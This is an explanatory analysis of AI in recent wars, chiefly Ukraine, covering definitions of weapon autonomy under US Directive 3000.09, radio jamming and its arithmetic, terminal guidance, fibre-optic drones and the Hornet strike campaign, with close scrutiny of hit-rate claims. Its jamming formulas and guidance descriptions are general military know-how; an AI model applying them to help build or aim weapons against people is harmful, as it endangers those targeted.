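# What current wars show, and fail to show, about future warfare with AI

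## Degrees of autonomy, and how one war can be evidence about another

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in combat mainly to find targets, help people choose among them and steer weapons into them. Since 2020 such software has appeared in wars in Libya, Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Analysts and general staffs study these wars for hints about what a war between great powers might look like. Great powers are states with the forces and industry to fight another of the strongest states, today chiefly the United States, China and Russia. They have not yet fought each other with these weapons, so forecasts rely on smaller wars and simulations. Learning from the smaller wars requires precise terms, because "AI drone" covers very different machines, and care in applying findings from one war to another.

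### One truck, four ways to attack it

Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result the kill chain. In the simplest version, people do nearly all the work. For example, a soldier watching video from a reconnaissance drone notices dust on a dirt road fifteen kilometres behind the front line. He zooms in and judges the vehicle to be a military supply truck and not a farmer's. His commander approves an attack. A pilot in video goggles then flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone into the cab. The pilot steers this small, cheap drone through its own camera, and the attack usually destroys it. The first soldier, still watching, reports whether the truck is burning.

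That is remote control. The work shifts from people to software in different places under three other arrangements.

| Step | Remote control | Terminal guidance | Autonomous target selection | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | A person watches video | A person watches video | Software searches an area that a person has marked out | Software sifts video, intercepts and other data, and flags the truck |
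| Identify | A person judges what the vehicle is | A person judges, sometimes with software that outlines vehicles on the screen | Software compares the camera image with learned patterns | Software suggests a label and a priority; a person reviews them |
| Choose | A person picks this truck | A person picks this truck and locks the drone onto it | Software picks; no person approves this truck | A person approves or rejects the suggestion |
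| Strike | A pilot steers until impact | Software steers the last stretch | Software steers | Any weapon, under any of the other arrangements |
| Check | A person watches | A person watches, if a second drone is overhead | Often nobody, unless another drone is filming | Software may compare images from before and after; a person confirms |

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through its last seconds or minutes to a target a person has already chosen. The pilot marks the truck on the screen, and the program stores that patch of the image, finds it again in each new frame and corrects the flight path to keep it centred. The pilot's radio signal tends to fail during this stretch because the drone is low and the enemy may be jamming the signal by drowning it out with stronger noise. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study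 by the Washington think tank CSIS that drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, puts the software's recognition range at about one kilometre on average in combat and up to two in the best conditions, compared with 300 metres earlier.

With autonomous target selection, the weapon itself picks which object or person to strike, and no person approves that choice. People still decide to launch, mark out the search area, and may limit the search to trucks, but nobody decides which truck to hit. Drones flying without a live radio link have become fairly common in Ukraine, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out, but giving them the authority to select a target is a separate step. If a person chose the truck before the link went dead, the drone is using terminal guidance, even if it carries the same chip and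 leaves the same wreck as a drone that selected its own target.

A weapon's autonomy is the share of its tasks (navigating, and finding, choosing and striking targets) that it does without a person acting at that moment, so it comes in degrees. Academic writers often sort these degrees by the person's place in a "loop". A human *in* the loop must approve each engagement, while a human *on* the loop supervises and can step in to stop one.

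A decision-support system gathers intelligence and proposes or ranks targets for people to approve, before anyone has aimed a weapon. The truck may appear on an officer's screen as the eleventh entry in a list of forty, with a grid reference and a score. The weapon that then hits it might be an artillery shell with no software. A person has formally made the decision, but how meaningful that decision is depends on the information the person had and the time allowed to weigh it. This is an old problem. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy in one place, so he authorised fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software able to flag contradictions among those inputs might have changed the outcome,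 but he still wants a person to make the final decision.

### What Directive 3000.09 counts as autonomous

The official definition that other writers most often borrow comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets with no further action by its operator. This includes weapons that an operator can watch and override, which the department calls "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This class includes terminal guidance, as well as fire-and-forget missiles if their crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the intended target is in view when the seeker switches on.

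Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends largely on the phrase "specific target group", which means a discrete set, such as one particular formation of tanks or one flotilla. A type of target does not qualify, even a single model of tank. So an officer who sends a drone against a particular truck or convoy has used a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who sends the same drone against any truck on the road before noon has used an autonomous weapon, though a person set the limits in both cases.

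Some cases fall between the two. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a hypothetical brigade launching a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, and the directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

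The definition also does not depend on AI. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, detects and attacks radar transmitters on its own, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. Conversely, a very capable machine may run under tight human control. The American arms company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator merely supervising, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each engagement. A manufacturer's brochure is therefore weak evidence of whether a weapon acted autonomously in a war.

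The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats described this standard in 2016 as deliberately vague, since the right level changes with the setting. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to stay "in the loop", though people often report that it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected both errors for the 2012 version, and the 2023 text has the same structure. New autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming weapons are exempt from that review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need.

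The directive also does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so software that ranks trucks for a commander appears to fall outside it, however much the ranking affects what happens next. Other rules govern that part of the targeting process, and they are changing. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that gives AI a larger role in designating targets.

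The 2023 definitions above may also be out of date by now. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* still described the update as pending that week.

Most of the evidence about AI in combat comes from Ukraine, which had no legal or policy definition of autonomy when CSIS did its study. Ukrainian forces used "autonomous systems" and "unmanned systems" interchangeably, so a Ukrainian announcement about autonomous drones may be about drones that a pilot flies by hand.

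### Moving a finding from one war to another

The causes of an outcome in war are hard to separate because the weapons, the enemy, the ground and the season all vary together. Observers have also drawn the wrong lessons from past wars often enough to justify caution. Four questions help in judging what one war shows about another: what was observed and who reported it, which local conditions produced it, whether those conditions would hold in a war between great powers, and what the war could not have shown at all.

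In an invented example, Norland and Sudland fight for one summer over a river valley. Norland's defence ministry announces that its drones with terminal guidance hit eight of every ten trucks they attacked.

The ministry that produced the figure is also asking its allies to pay for more drones, and it may have counted only the drones that reached a truck. If Norland launched 100 drones, lost 50 on the way to jamming, crashes and flat batteries, and hit trucks with 40 of the rest, its success rate was 80 per cent of the drones that reached a truck but 40 per cent of those launched. Real reports also rely on interested sources. The best-known account of drones killing soldiers with no human approval, from a test in Ukraine around mid-2024, comes from one Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026),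 in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, treats the same test as an established event. Better evidence may never emerge, because a drone with no data link can leave no operator's log or video.

Even if the 80 per cent is sound, local conditions pushed the hit rate up. The valley had one paved road, no trees and clear skies, and Sudland's army drove a single old model of truck, of which Norland had thousands of photographs. Ukraine's push for autonomy has local causes too. Russia has far more soldiers, and CSIS found that Ukrainian officials regard taking their own people out of direct combat as a matter of survival. China's ban on selling Ukraine key drone and electronic components has also shaped what Ukrainian engineers build. They train small recognition models on small sets of images so that the programs run on cheap chips, and they have to keep adding new battlefield data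 as the enemy changes its camouflage. That method suits a long war against a familiar enemy, but it might work much less well in the first week of a war against an unfamiliar one.

Some of the valley's conditions would not hold in a war between great powers. Sudland had almost no air force, whereas China or the United States would bomb the launch crews. Other changes could favour the software. Ramos argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little clutter, but cannot replace human judgment in close ground combat, among rubble, wrecks and civilians. If he is right, poor results in a ruined Ukrainian town are weak evidence about how well the software would find warships. But his argument comes from experience on land, and an enemy at sea can create clutter with decoys.

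A mechanism usually carries over from one war to another better than a number does. Terminal guidance helps because the drone no longer needs its radio link when the link is weakest. It should therefore help wherever an enemy jams, but the 80 per cent figure is specific to the valley.

The last question is what to conclude when a war provides no evidence about a risk. Norland and Sudland had no nuclear weapons, satellites or navies. They could fight for ten years without showing how a government reacts when cheap drones land near its nuclear missiles, so the absence of a disaster in the valley would not be reassuring on that point. Evidence is also missing for a common fear about AI in war, which Small Wars Journal compares to a "flash crash", the sudden market collapse that trading programs can cause by reacting to one another. The fear is that both sides let machines engage without approval,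 and the fighting escalates faster than people can step in. This could be observed only in a war where both sides had handed machines the decision to fire on a large scale, and no publicly known war has met that condition.

Five wars supply most of the evidence, and they differ a good deal in length, in scale and in how much outsiders could check.

| War | Dates | Opponents | Kind of AI involved |
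|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Second civil war, 2014–2020; the disputed drone attacks date from 2020 | The UN-recognised government against the forces of Khalifa Haftar | Loitering munitions (drones that circle until a target appears, then dive into it); analysts dispute whether they selected targets autonomously |
| Ukraine | Since Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022 | Russia against Ukraine | Target recognition and terminal guidance on drones; decision-support systems; a few reports of autonomous target selection |
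| Gaza | October 2023 to the ceasefire of October 2025 | Israel against Hamas and allied groups | Decision-support systems that propose buildings and people as targets |
| India and Pakistan | 7–10 May 2025 | India against Pakistan | Attack drones and loitering munitions; little public detail on their software |
| Iran | From 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel against Iran | Decision-support systems for finding and ranking targets |

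## Jamming and terminal guidance on the Ukrainian front

An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio signals. One carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and the other carries the camera picture back to the pilot's goggles. If either fails, the drone usually crashes. Russia and Ukraine both jam these signals along the front, and much of the AI they have put on drones is meant to finish an attack after the signals are lost.

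### Why the link fails close to the target

The link breaks when the jammer's noise, as it reaches the drone, is too strong compared with the pilot's signal. In free space, with no hills or trees in the way, a radio signal spreads over a growing sphere, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. This gives a simple formula for the jamming-to-signal ratio at the drone:

J/S = (Pj·Gj / Ps·Gs) · (ds/dj)²

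P is transmitting power, G is antenna gain (how strongly an antenna concentrates its power towards the drone) and d is the distance to the drone. Values marked j are for the jammer, and those marked s are for the pilot's station.

Suppose the pilot is 5 km from the drone with a 1-watt transmitter, and a 10-watt jammer stands next to the target, 500 metres from the drone. The antenna gains are equal and cancel out. The jamming-to-signal ratio is 10 × (5,000/500)², or 1,000, which is 30 decibels (dB). The jammer's greater power accounts for a factor of 10 and its position for a factor of 100. Once the drone is 50 metres from the jammer, the ratio reaches 100,000. Switching to a 10-watt transmitter would cut the ratio only by a factor of 10, and would make the pilot easier for enemy direction-finders to locate.

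In theory, the 10-watt jammer would match the pilot's signal from nearly 16 km away, but the portable jammers that Russian units place around valuable equipment protect a radius of only 200 to 300 metres, according to Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS. Such a jammer usually has to spread its power over many frequencies, because its crew does not know which one the drone is using, and terrain absorbs part of the signal. Russia also runs larger, generator-powered jammers that cover much wider areas.

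Terrain also weakens the pilot's signal, so a link can fail with no jammer nearby. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jakub Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, describes six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. He watched drones lose contact as they descended behind buildings and trees, with the pilot up to 10 km away. A pilot could climb, point the drone at the target and let inertia carry it in, but while this might hit a truck, it would rarely hit a doorway.

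Jajcay also recorded that enemy jamming brought down the drone on 31 per cent of his team's sorties. Another 3 per cent failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning, and at least 3 per cent because another drone was using the same channel. These figures come from one team in one sector with heavy fighting, but Jajcay had no product to sell and counted failures as well as hits.

### False positions

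Jamming also affects satellite navigation, on which most long-range weapons have relied. A navigation satellite is about 20,000 km away and radiates the equivalent of roughly 500 watts towards the Earth. By the same formula, the signal from the 10-watt jammer at a distance of 10 km is about 80,000 times stronger (49 dB) when it reaches the receiver. Navigation receivers can recover a signal from well below the noise, but an ordinary one cannot do so against jamming that strong.

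A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. A spoofer sends imitations with slightly altered timing, so the receiver computes a position that looks valid but is wrong. Jamming leaves the autopilot with no position, which software can easily detect and respond to by switching to another method. After successful spoofing, the autopilot may keep steering towards the wrong place unless it can check the position against another source.

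One defence against jamming is an antenna with many elements. A processor combines their signals to reduce reception from the direction of the interference. An array can in principle suppress one fewer source than it has elements. Militarnyi's *32-Element CRPA Antenna, Likely Manufactured in Alabuga* (2026) reports such an antenna in the wreck of a Geran-4, a Russian long-range attack drone. Cheap FPV drones are mostly unaffected by jamming of satellite navigation, because they have no satellite receiver. Jajcay's pilots navigated by their knowledge of the ground and by spoken directions from a colleague watching the video.

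### Changing frequencies

The oldest way to counter a jammer is to move to a frequency it does not cover. With frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver switch channels many times a second in a sequence that only they share, so the jammer must spread its power across the channels they might use. If the 10 watts in the example cover 100 channels, each gets only 0.1 watt, and the ratio of noise to signal at 500 metres drops from 1,000 to 10. The noise is still stronger there, but the distance at which it equals the pilot's signal shrinks from about 16 km to 1.6 km. Hopping therefore lets a drone get closer before the link fails, though the link is still hardest to keep on the last stretch.

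During Jajcay's time at the front, most FPV drones used plain analogue radio on a handful of channels, and as many as a dozen teams might compete for them. A team sometimes waited half an hour for a free channel. Frequency hopping was only starting to appear.

Expensive drones also had trouble when their makers had not expected jamming. The American company Skydio told CSIS that its X2 reconnaissance drone, designed to US military requirements from the early 2010s, failed against Russian jamming in 2022 because it used fixed frequencies. Skydio's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine over the next two years while developing its jam-resistant replacement, the X10D, which can fly without satellite navigation. An army that has not recently fought under jamming could easily make the same mistake.

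### Fibre-optic cable

A drone controlled through a hair-thin glass fibre that it unreels behind it has no radio link to jam. The pilot receives video until impact, even when the drone is behind a building, and doesn't need a free radio channel. The battery also lasts longer because it doesn't power a radio transmitter, so the pilot can land the drone beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle.

The cable snags on obstacles and tangles if the drone circles or doubles back. When Jajcay wrote, a drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model of similar range, Ukraine was chronically short of cable, and several pilots he knew avoided it. Range has since become less of a constraint. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, described Russian fibre-optic drones that relay signals to other drones, reportedly extending their reach to as much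 as 60 km.

The fibre-optic drone has spread faster than any AI system on the front. *Ministry of Defense allows adjustment of contract prices for fiber-optic drones* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, cites defence ministry figures that the procurement agency delivered 374,000 of them in 2025. By April 2026 the army had received additional drones equal to more than 92 per cent of that total. *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*, from the Kyiv Independent, puts the agency's 2025 deliveries of all FPV drones at 2.4 million, so fibre-optic models made up about 16 per cent if that total includes them. The share is now far higher in Ukraine's National Guard, where fibre-optic models make up 70 per cent of the drones used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

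Under heavy jamming, both armies put much of their effort into a method that keeps a person in control to the last metre, which is evidence against the claim that jamming makes autonomous weapons inevitable. The method works because the distances are short and the drones fly over land. It would not help a drone that has to cross a hundred kilometres of sea.

### Machine vision, step by step

The third answer to jamming is machine vision, which takes over the pilot's work once the link is lost. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, follows the usual sequence. According to CSIS, the pilot enters a code before take-off, so that the enemy cannot use the targeting functions of a captured drone. In flight, the screen displays the strength of the radio signal relative to the noise. If that figure falls towards zero, the pilot switches on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and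 direction, and the drone flies on blindly until it leaves the jammed area.

With one system, when the drone nears the target, the pilot searches the video, which has an enlarged view in one corner, and locks onto a point. With another, from the Kyiv company The Fourth Law, the pilot flicks a switch once and a red square appears around the target. The Fourth Law's module, a camera and a small computer board, cost between $50 and $100 when CSIS visited.

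Two programs then run together, one tracking the truck and the other steering the drone. A neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline as it grows and turns in the picture. Keeping a moving target centred produces a chase from behind, so designers of guided missiles have long used a better rule. They turn the missile in proportion to how fast the direction to the target is changing, which leads it to a meeting point ahead of the target. If the radio still works, a VGI-9 pilot can adjust the aim slightly towards thinner armour; otherwise the software completes the attack alone.

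Besides resisting jamming, terminal guidance reduces the problem of video delay and shortens training. Pilots told CSIS that the drone's video reaches their screens two to three seconds late. A truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot may be steering at a place the truck has left, while software on the drone receives the image with almost no delay. Soldiers can learn the automatic mode in half an hour to a day, whereas the basic Ukrainian pilot's course took about five weeks in Jajcay's time and still left its graduates short of experience.

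The software can defeat the jammer only if it locks on from far enough away. If the jammer's range is 300 metres, a lock from 500 metres happens before the drone reaches the jamming, and a drone flying at 100 km/h then has 18 seconds left to fly. By 200 metres, the link may already have failed. The camera is a large part of why locking on from a distance is difficult. Suppose an FPV camera spreads a 120-degree view over 720 pixels. A six-metre truck seen side-on from 500 metres is then about four pixels long, which is very little for a program to recognise or follow. From 100 metres it is about 20 pixels long. A narrower lens puts more pixels on the truck but makes it harder to find.

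Machine vision can also replace satellite navigation over a whole route. In one method, called visual odometry, the software estimates how far the drone has moved by comparing successive pictures of the ground. Small errors add up, so the estimate drifts with distance. Matching the ground against stored images removes the drift, since each match gives a fresh position. Cheap drones can now carry an image-matching system of this kind. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), an investigation of Russian long-range weapons, points out that American Tomahawk cruise missiles already had one in the 1980s.

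Ukraine's long-range attack drones have to cross a strip of Russian electronic warfare about 60 km wide along the border. An industry source told CSIS that some of them follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints by comparing what their sensors see with stored satellite and terrain data. This matching works less well where the terrain has changed or has few features to compare, as under fresh snow or over open water. It also may not guide the drone through the attack itself. CSIS found that operators of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone with a range of over 1,000 km, flew the final approach largely by hand. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (September 2026), an overview by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, still judged that AI could navigate and correct a course under jamming but could not fully replace the operator.

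### How many drones it takes to hit something

The most widely repeated figures on terminal guidance come from Bondar's CSIS study, in which software that flies the drone to its target raises the hit rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. If the attempts are independent, an army would need an average of 5 to 10 drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. This is similar to the study's own estimate of eight or nine drones per target without the software and one or two with it.

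| Source | What the rate covers | Hit rate | Attempts per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | FPV drones flown by hand | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| CSIS | Highly skilled pilots, by hand | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| CSIS | With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |
| Jajcay | All sorties that took off | 43% | 2.3 |
| Jajcay | Sorties flown plus requests the team declined | 20–30% | 3.3–5 |

The improvement depends on the pilot's skill. The rates imply that software multiplies a typical pilot's hits by 3.5 to 8. CSIS summarises this as three to four times, which fits only if the hit rate for hand-flown drones is at the top of its range. For a highly skilled pilot, the gain is 1.4 to 2.7 times. The comparison may therefore reflect both the software's effect and the average pilot's inexperience.

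The rates also come from the study's interviews, not from a trial or a log of sorties, and some of the people interviewed made the software. It is unclear whether the 70 to 80 per cent covers every drone launched or only those whose pilots got close enough to lock on. A hit meant landing within what operators called a "reasonable radius", which might disable a tank without destroying it.

Jajcay's tally allows a rough check of the CSIS range. His team hit with 43 per cent of its sorties and lost 31 per cent to enemy jamming. If terminal guidance had turned every jammed sortie into a hit, the rate would have been 74 per cent, well within the range. But jamming must have brought down some of those drones before the pilot could see a target, and lock-on would not have helped them. Software might also have prevented some crashes due to pilot error, which would raise the figure. Still, 74 per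 cent looks more like the result of a good day than an average that an army could plan on.

Jajcay estimated that a sortie cost about $500 in materiel, so a $100 module would add a fifth to the cost. His team would have broken even if the module had raised its hit rate from 43 to 52 per cent. But he doubted that the hits were worth much, because most of his team's sorties struck targets that a mortar or a reusable bomber drone had already hit, and a mortar shell cost less than $100. If most hits are second strikes, a better hit rate saves money but changes little on the battlefield.

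### From demonstration to the front

Units did not adopt the software quickly in 2024, which suggests that it worked less well in general use than interviewees reported. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces began buying about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, out of a total of nearly 2 million, or one in 200. Mezha's *Robot war is delayed* recounts how the first videos of Ukrainian FPV drones completing attacks by machine vision appeared in early 2024 and set off talk of a revolution, and explains why that revolution did not arrive.

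*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, who had been testing machine vision for almost two years, called the technology "raw". He said it generally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters struggled to get within range of a target, lost moving targets, and had cameras that could not recognise anything at 500 metres. Another manufacturer's chief executive had complained the year before about weak guidance algorithms. Russian jammers along the front line were also breaking drones' radio links soon after launch, long before there was a target to lock onto.

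That testimony conflicts with the recognition range of about one kilometre that CSIS had reported three months earlier. Both accounts rely on manufacturers' claims. Different cameras may explain some of the gap. A company showing its product to visitors may also describe it more favourably than an engineer explaining why deliveries are late.

Russia's experience was similar. In the second half of 2023, the Lancet-3, a loitering munition, became the first Russian drone with machine vision. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locks onto an armoured vehicle, then veers off at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The cause is unclear from the footage, but a tracking program can drift when something beside the target looks more like the stored picture than the target now does. Once the link is lost, nobody can correct the error. Meanwhile,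 both armies turned to fibre-optic cable, which was simpler and already worked.

Ukrainian AI drones had become considerably better at hitting moving targets by late 2026. In September 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) reported that they could not hit moving trucks, although two manufacturers had told CSIS earlier that year that theirs could. A year later, the defence ministry and Brave1, the state's defence-technology hub, tested this ability. According to *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (Шподарева, 2026), each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and strike it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven companies passed. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct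 large-scale testing of drones* calls this the first large-scale test of the technology under one scenario and clear criteria.

Three attempts are too few to judge any one company, since a system that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. The combined results are stronger evidence. If all seven systems hit only half the time, six or more would pass in one trial out of 16, whereas if they hit 80 per cent of the time, about six should pass. The trial is therefore consistent with the CSIS study's figure for drones that have already reached the target area. Шподарева mentions no jammers, decoys or smoke in describing the scenario.

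Several reports indicate how far the technology had spread:

- The ministry put the number of AI and machine-vision systems in use at more than 70 types, and said that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of 2026, in Шподарева's account. It insisted that a person still decides to strike. Without the starting number, a tenfold rise could mean very different things.
- In July 2026 the Ukrainian authorities formally approved an FPV drone fitted with The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module, as 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026) reported. The module steers for the last 400 to 500 metres, by Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which draws on the French newspaper Le Monde.
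- The Fourth Law merged with the camera maker Odd Systems in December 2026. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026), the two companies' cameras and autonomy modules are on hundreds of thousands of drones, and more than 70 military units use the autonomy systems.

The last claim is the largest, and it comes from a company that is increasing production and raising investment. Its figure combines cameras and autonomy modules, so the number of drones with terminal guidance could be much lower. NV quotes a Pentagon official, Travis Metz, who expected Ukraine to build 6 to 7 million small FPV attack drones in 2026. Even if 500,000 of them carried The Fourth Law's guidance, that would be 7 or 8 per cent of the year's output. Other companies sell similar modules, and nobody has published a total. Most likely, terminal guidance had become normal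 equipment in many units while most FPV drones still flew without it.

Terminal guidance has probably gone further on larger drones, such as the Hornet, a mid-range strike drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply lines. The Aviationist's *UK Successfully Test-fired Three Low-Cost, Deep-Strike Weapons Intended for Ukraine* (2026) describes both sides flying attack drones by remote control to the target zone, where onboard AI takes over. It is also getting harder for outsiders to tell terminal guidance from autonomous target selection. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), the Khartiia brigade says the AI on its Bumblebee drones can pick out a particular target, lock on and strike with or without a pilot. Investigators have attributed a few attacks to drones that chose their own targets.

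### Jamming by a stronger opponent

The formula holds in any war, so an attacker without cable will want software to guide the weapon over the last stretch. How early the software has to take over depends on the strength of the jamming. In Ukraine a pilot can often see the target before the link fails, so a person can choose the target and the weapon can count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

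A great power could cut the link much earlier. Suppose an aircraft 50 km from the drone carries a 1,000-watt jammer, with an antenna that concentrates the power a hundredfold. If the pilot again transmits at 1 watt from 5 km away, the ratio is 100,000 × (5/50)², which is 1,000 again. The aircraft would do from 50 km what the small jammer did from 500 metres, and few hills would block the noise from its altitude. Russia has such aircraft, but Ukrainian air defences limit how close they can come. A module that takes over for the last 500 metres would not help a pilot who lost the picture before reaching the target area.

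An attack also depends on connections other than the drone's own link. Ukraine's long-range drones rely on intelligence from allies and on satellite images loaded before launch. Its units share targets through Delta, a military network that combines video, satellite images and other reports on one digital map. An opponent that could jam or destroy satellites and break the datalinks between headquarters would disrupt the steps in which people find and choose targets. Radio jamming doesn't affect cameras, but lasers can dazzle them, and smoke and decoys can mislead the software that interprets their images.

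The closest thing to a test in the CSIS study is a 2024 demonstration in Ukraine by the American company Shield AI. Its V-BAT reconnaissance drone flew through interference from seven powerful jammers, then flew 95 km into contested territory and located a Russian air-defence battery for a rocket strike. Shield AI ran the demonstration itself, and having one drone report coordinates is much easier than coordinating hundreds of drones.

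Against a fixed target such as a bridge or a port, a commander who expects to lose every link can still choose the target in advance and load images of it into the weapon. Ships and mobile missile launchers move, so once the links are gone, the commander can either call off the attack or send a weapon that picks its own target in a given area. Jamming in Ukraine has mostly shifted steering to software. Jamming on the scale of a great power could push commanders to let software choose targets too. Ukrainian hit rates do not measure how well it would choose, because nearly all of them come from attacks that began with a pilot who had seen the target.

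## Ukraine's 2026 campaign against Russian supply lines

In the spring of 2026 Ukrainian units began hunting Russian trucks, fuel tankers and trains as far as 160 km behind the front. They used mid-range strike drones, which are one-way attack drones that hit targets roughly 30 to 200 km away, and relied most on the American-designed Hornet. A defence source told the military publisher Janes that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). If so, this was probably the first large campaign in which software guided most of one weapon's attacks. Some analysts also credit the campaign with halting Russia's advance, but that is much harder to establish.

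### The Hornet

Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes the Hornet. In July 2025, under its earlier name Swift Beat, the company agreed to supply Ukraine with drones. It does not publish the Hornet's specifications, so most of what outsiders know comes from Russian examinations of wrecks, which *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) compiles. The loaded aircraft weighs about 15 kg, has a wingspan of 2.2 metres and cruises on an electric motor at 100 to 120 km/h. Its warhead weighs up to 4.5 kg, enough to destroy a truck or a lightly armoured vehicle.

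Price estimates range from under €5,000, according to an analyst at the German newspaper Bild, to $12,000 for some versions, according to Euromaidan Press. *Offensive Lockdown*, a June 2026 analysis by Re: Russia, puts the price of a Russian Lancet with similar range and payload at about $68,000.

The Hornet's range depends on who has modified it. An anonymous drone officer of the First Corps Azov, a formation of Ukraine's National Guard, told TWZ in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that the standard drone reaches 50 km, and that his corps and other units change the propulsion and radios to reach 250 km. The source who spoke to Janes gave a range of more than 200 km. A drone that can fly for two hours at cruising speed would cover 200 to 240 km in still air, so the officer's figure is near the limit. Some of the extra range may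 come from carrying less explosive, since Russian examiners have found warheads as light as 0.2 kg.

The drone's radio is hard to detect and jam. It can send video in bands that most Russian drone detectors do not cover, through a Starlink satellite terminal, or through a mesh network of radios that relay each other's traffic. The pilot's commands travel on frequencies that Russian soldiers' handsets also use, so jamming them may also cut off the radios of nearby Russian units.

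### From catapult to strike

Before a mission, intelligence staff set priorities, such as a type of vehicle carrying a type of cargo. Commanders divide the roads among units, and each unit sends drones over its stretch in what the Azov officer called "hunting mode". By then, people have chosen a place and a category of target, but not a particular vehicle.

A compressed-air catapult launches the drone. According to the British outlet Forces News, it navigates across the front by comparing the view from a downward-facing camera with stored maps, and transmits only once it is far behind Russian lines. Over the road it usually flies below 200 metres. The software marks vehicles on the operator's screen and labels their type. The Ukrainian outlet United24 Media relayed a Bild report that the software also ranks the targets and that an operator approves one before the strike. Shumlianskyi also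 says the operator chooses the target.

The drone can lock on to a truck from 300 to 500 metres away. A jammer on the truck can then no longer stop it, and it dives at up to 200 km/h. It can still miss, and Russian observers recorded failed dives in which the software had not allowed for small obstacles or could not turn the drone sharply enough.

It is not known whether a person approves every strike. The Azov officer said the software can run the whole attack, from recognising a vehicle to hitting it, which lets a crew launch several drones at once. He first said that a person "usually" makes the final decision, then that his corps reserves it "exclusively" for the operator. Those are different rules, and he could speak only for his own corps. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that a Hornet can select a truck without any connection to its pilot, but that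 the precise role of AI is unclear. Modern Ghana reprinted the France 24 investigation as *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). Perennial Autonomy declined to comment for the investigation, and the Ukrainian army did not reply.

Russian testimony is no more reliable. Dmitry Kuzyakin, who heads a Russian drone design centre, told a state broadcaster in July that the Americans had left the Hornet's choice of target entirely to code, which might hit a bus full of children (Фещук 2026, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*). In October he said the drone had no "smart AI", only preset algorithms for navigation and recognition (Lenta.ru 2026, *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли*). Both statements could be true, because a preset program can pick a target. But the first was useful for accusing Ukraine and its supplier,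 and the second for reassuring Russian readers.

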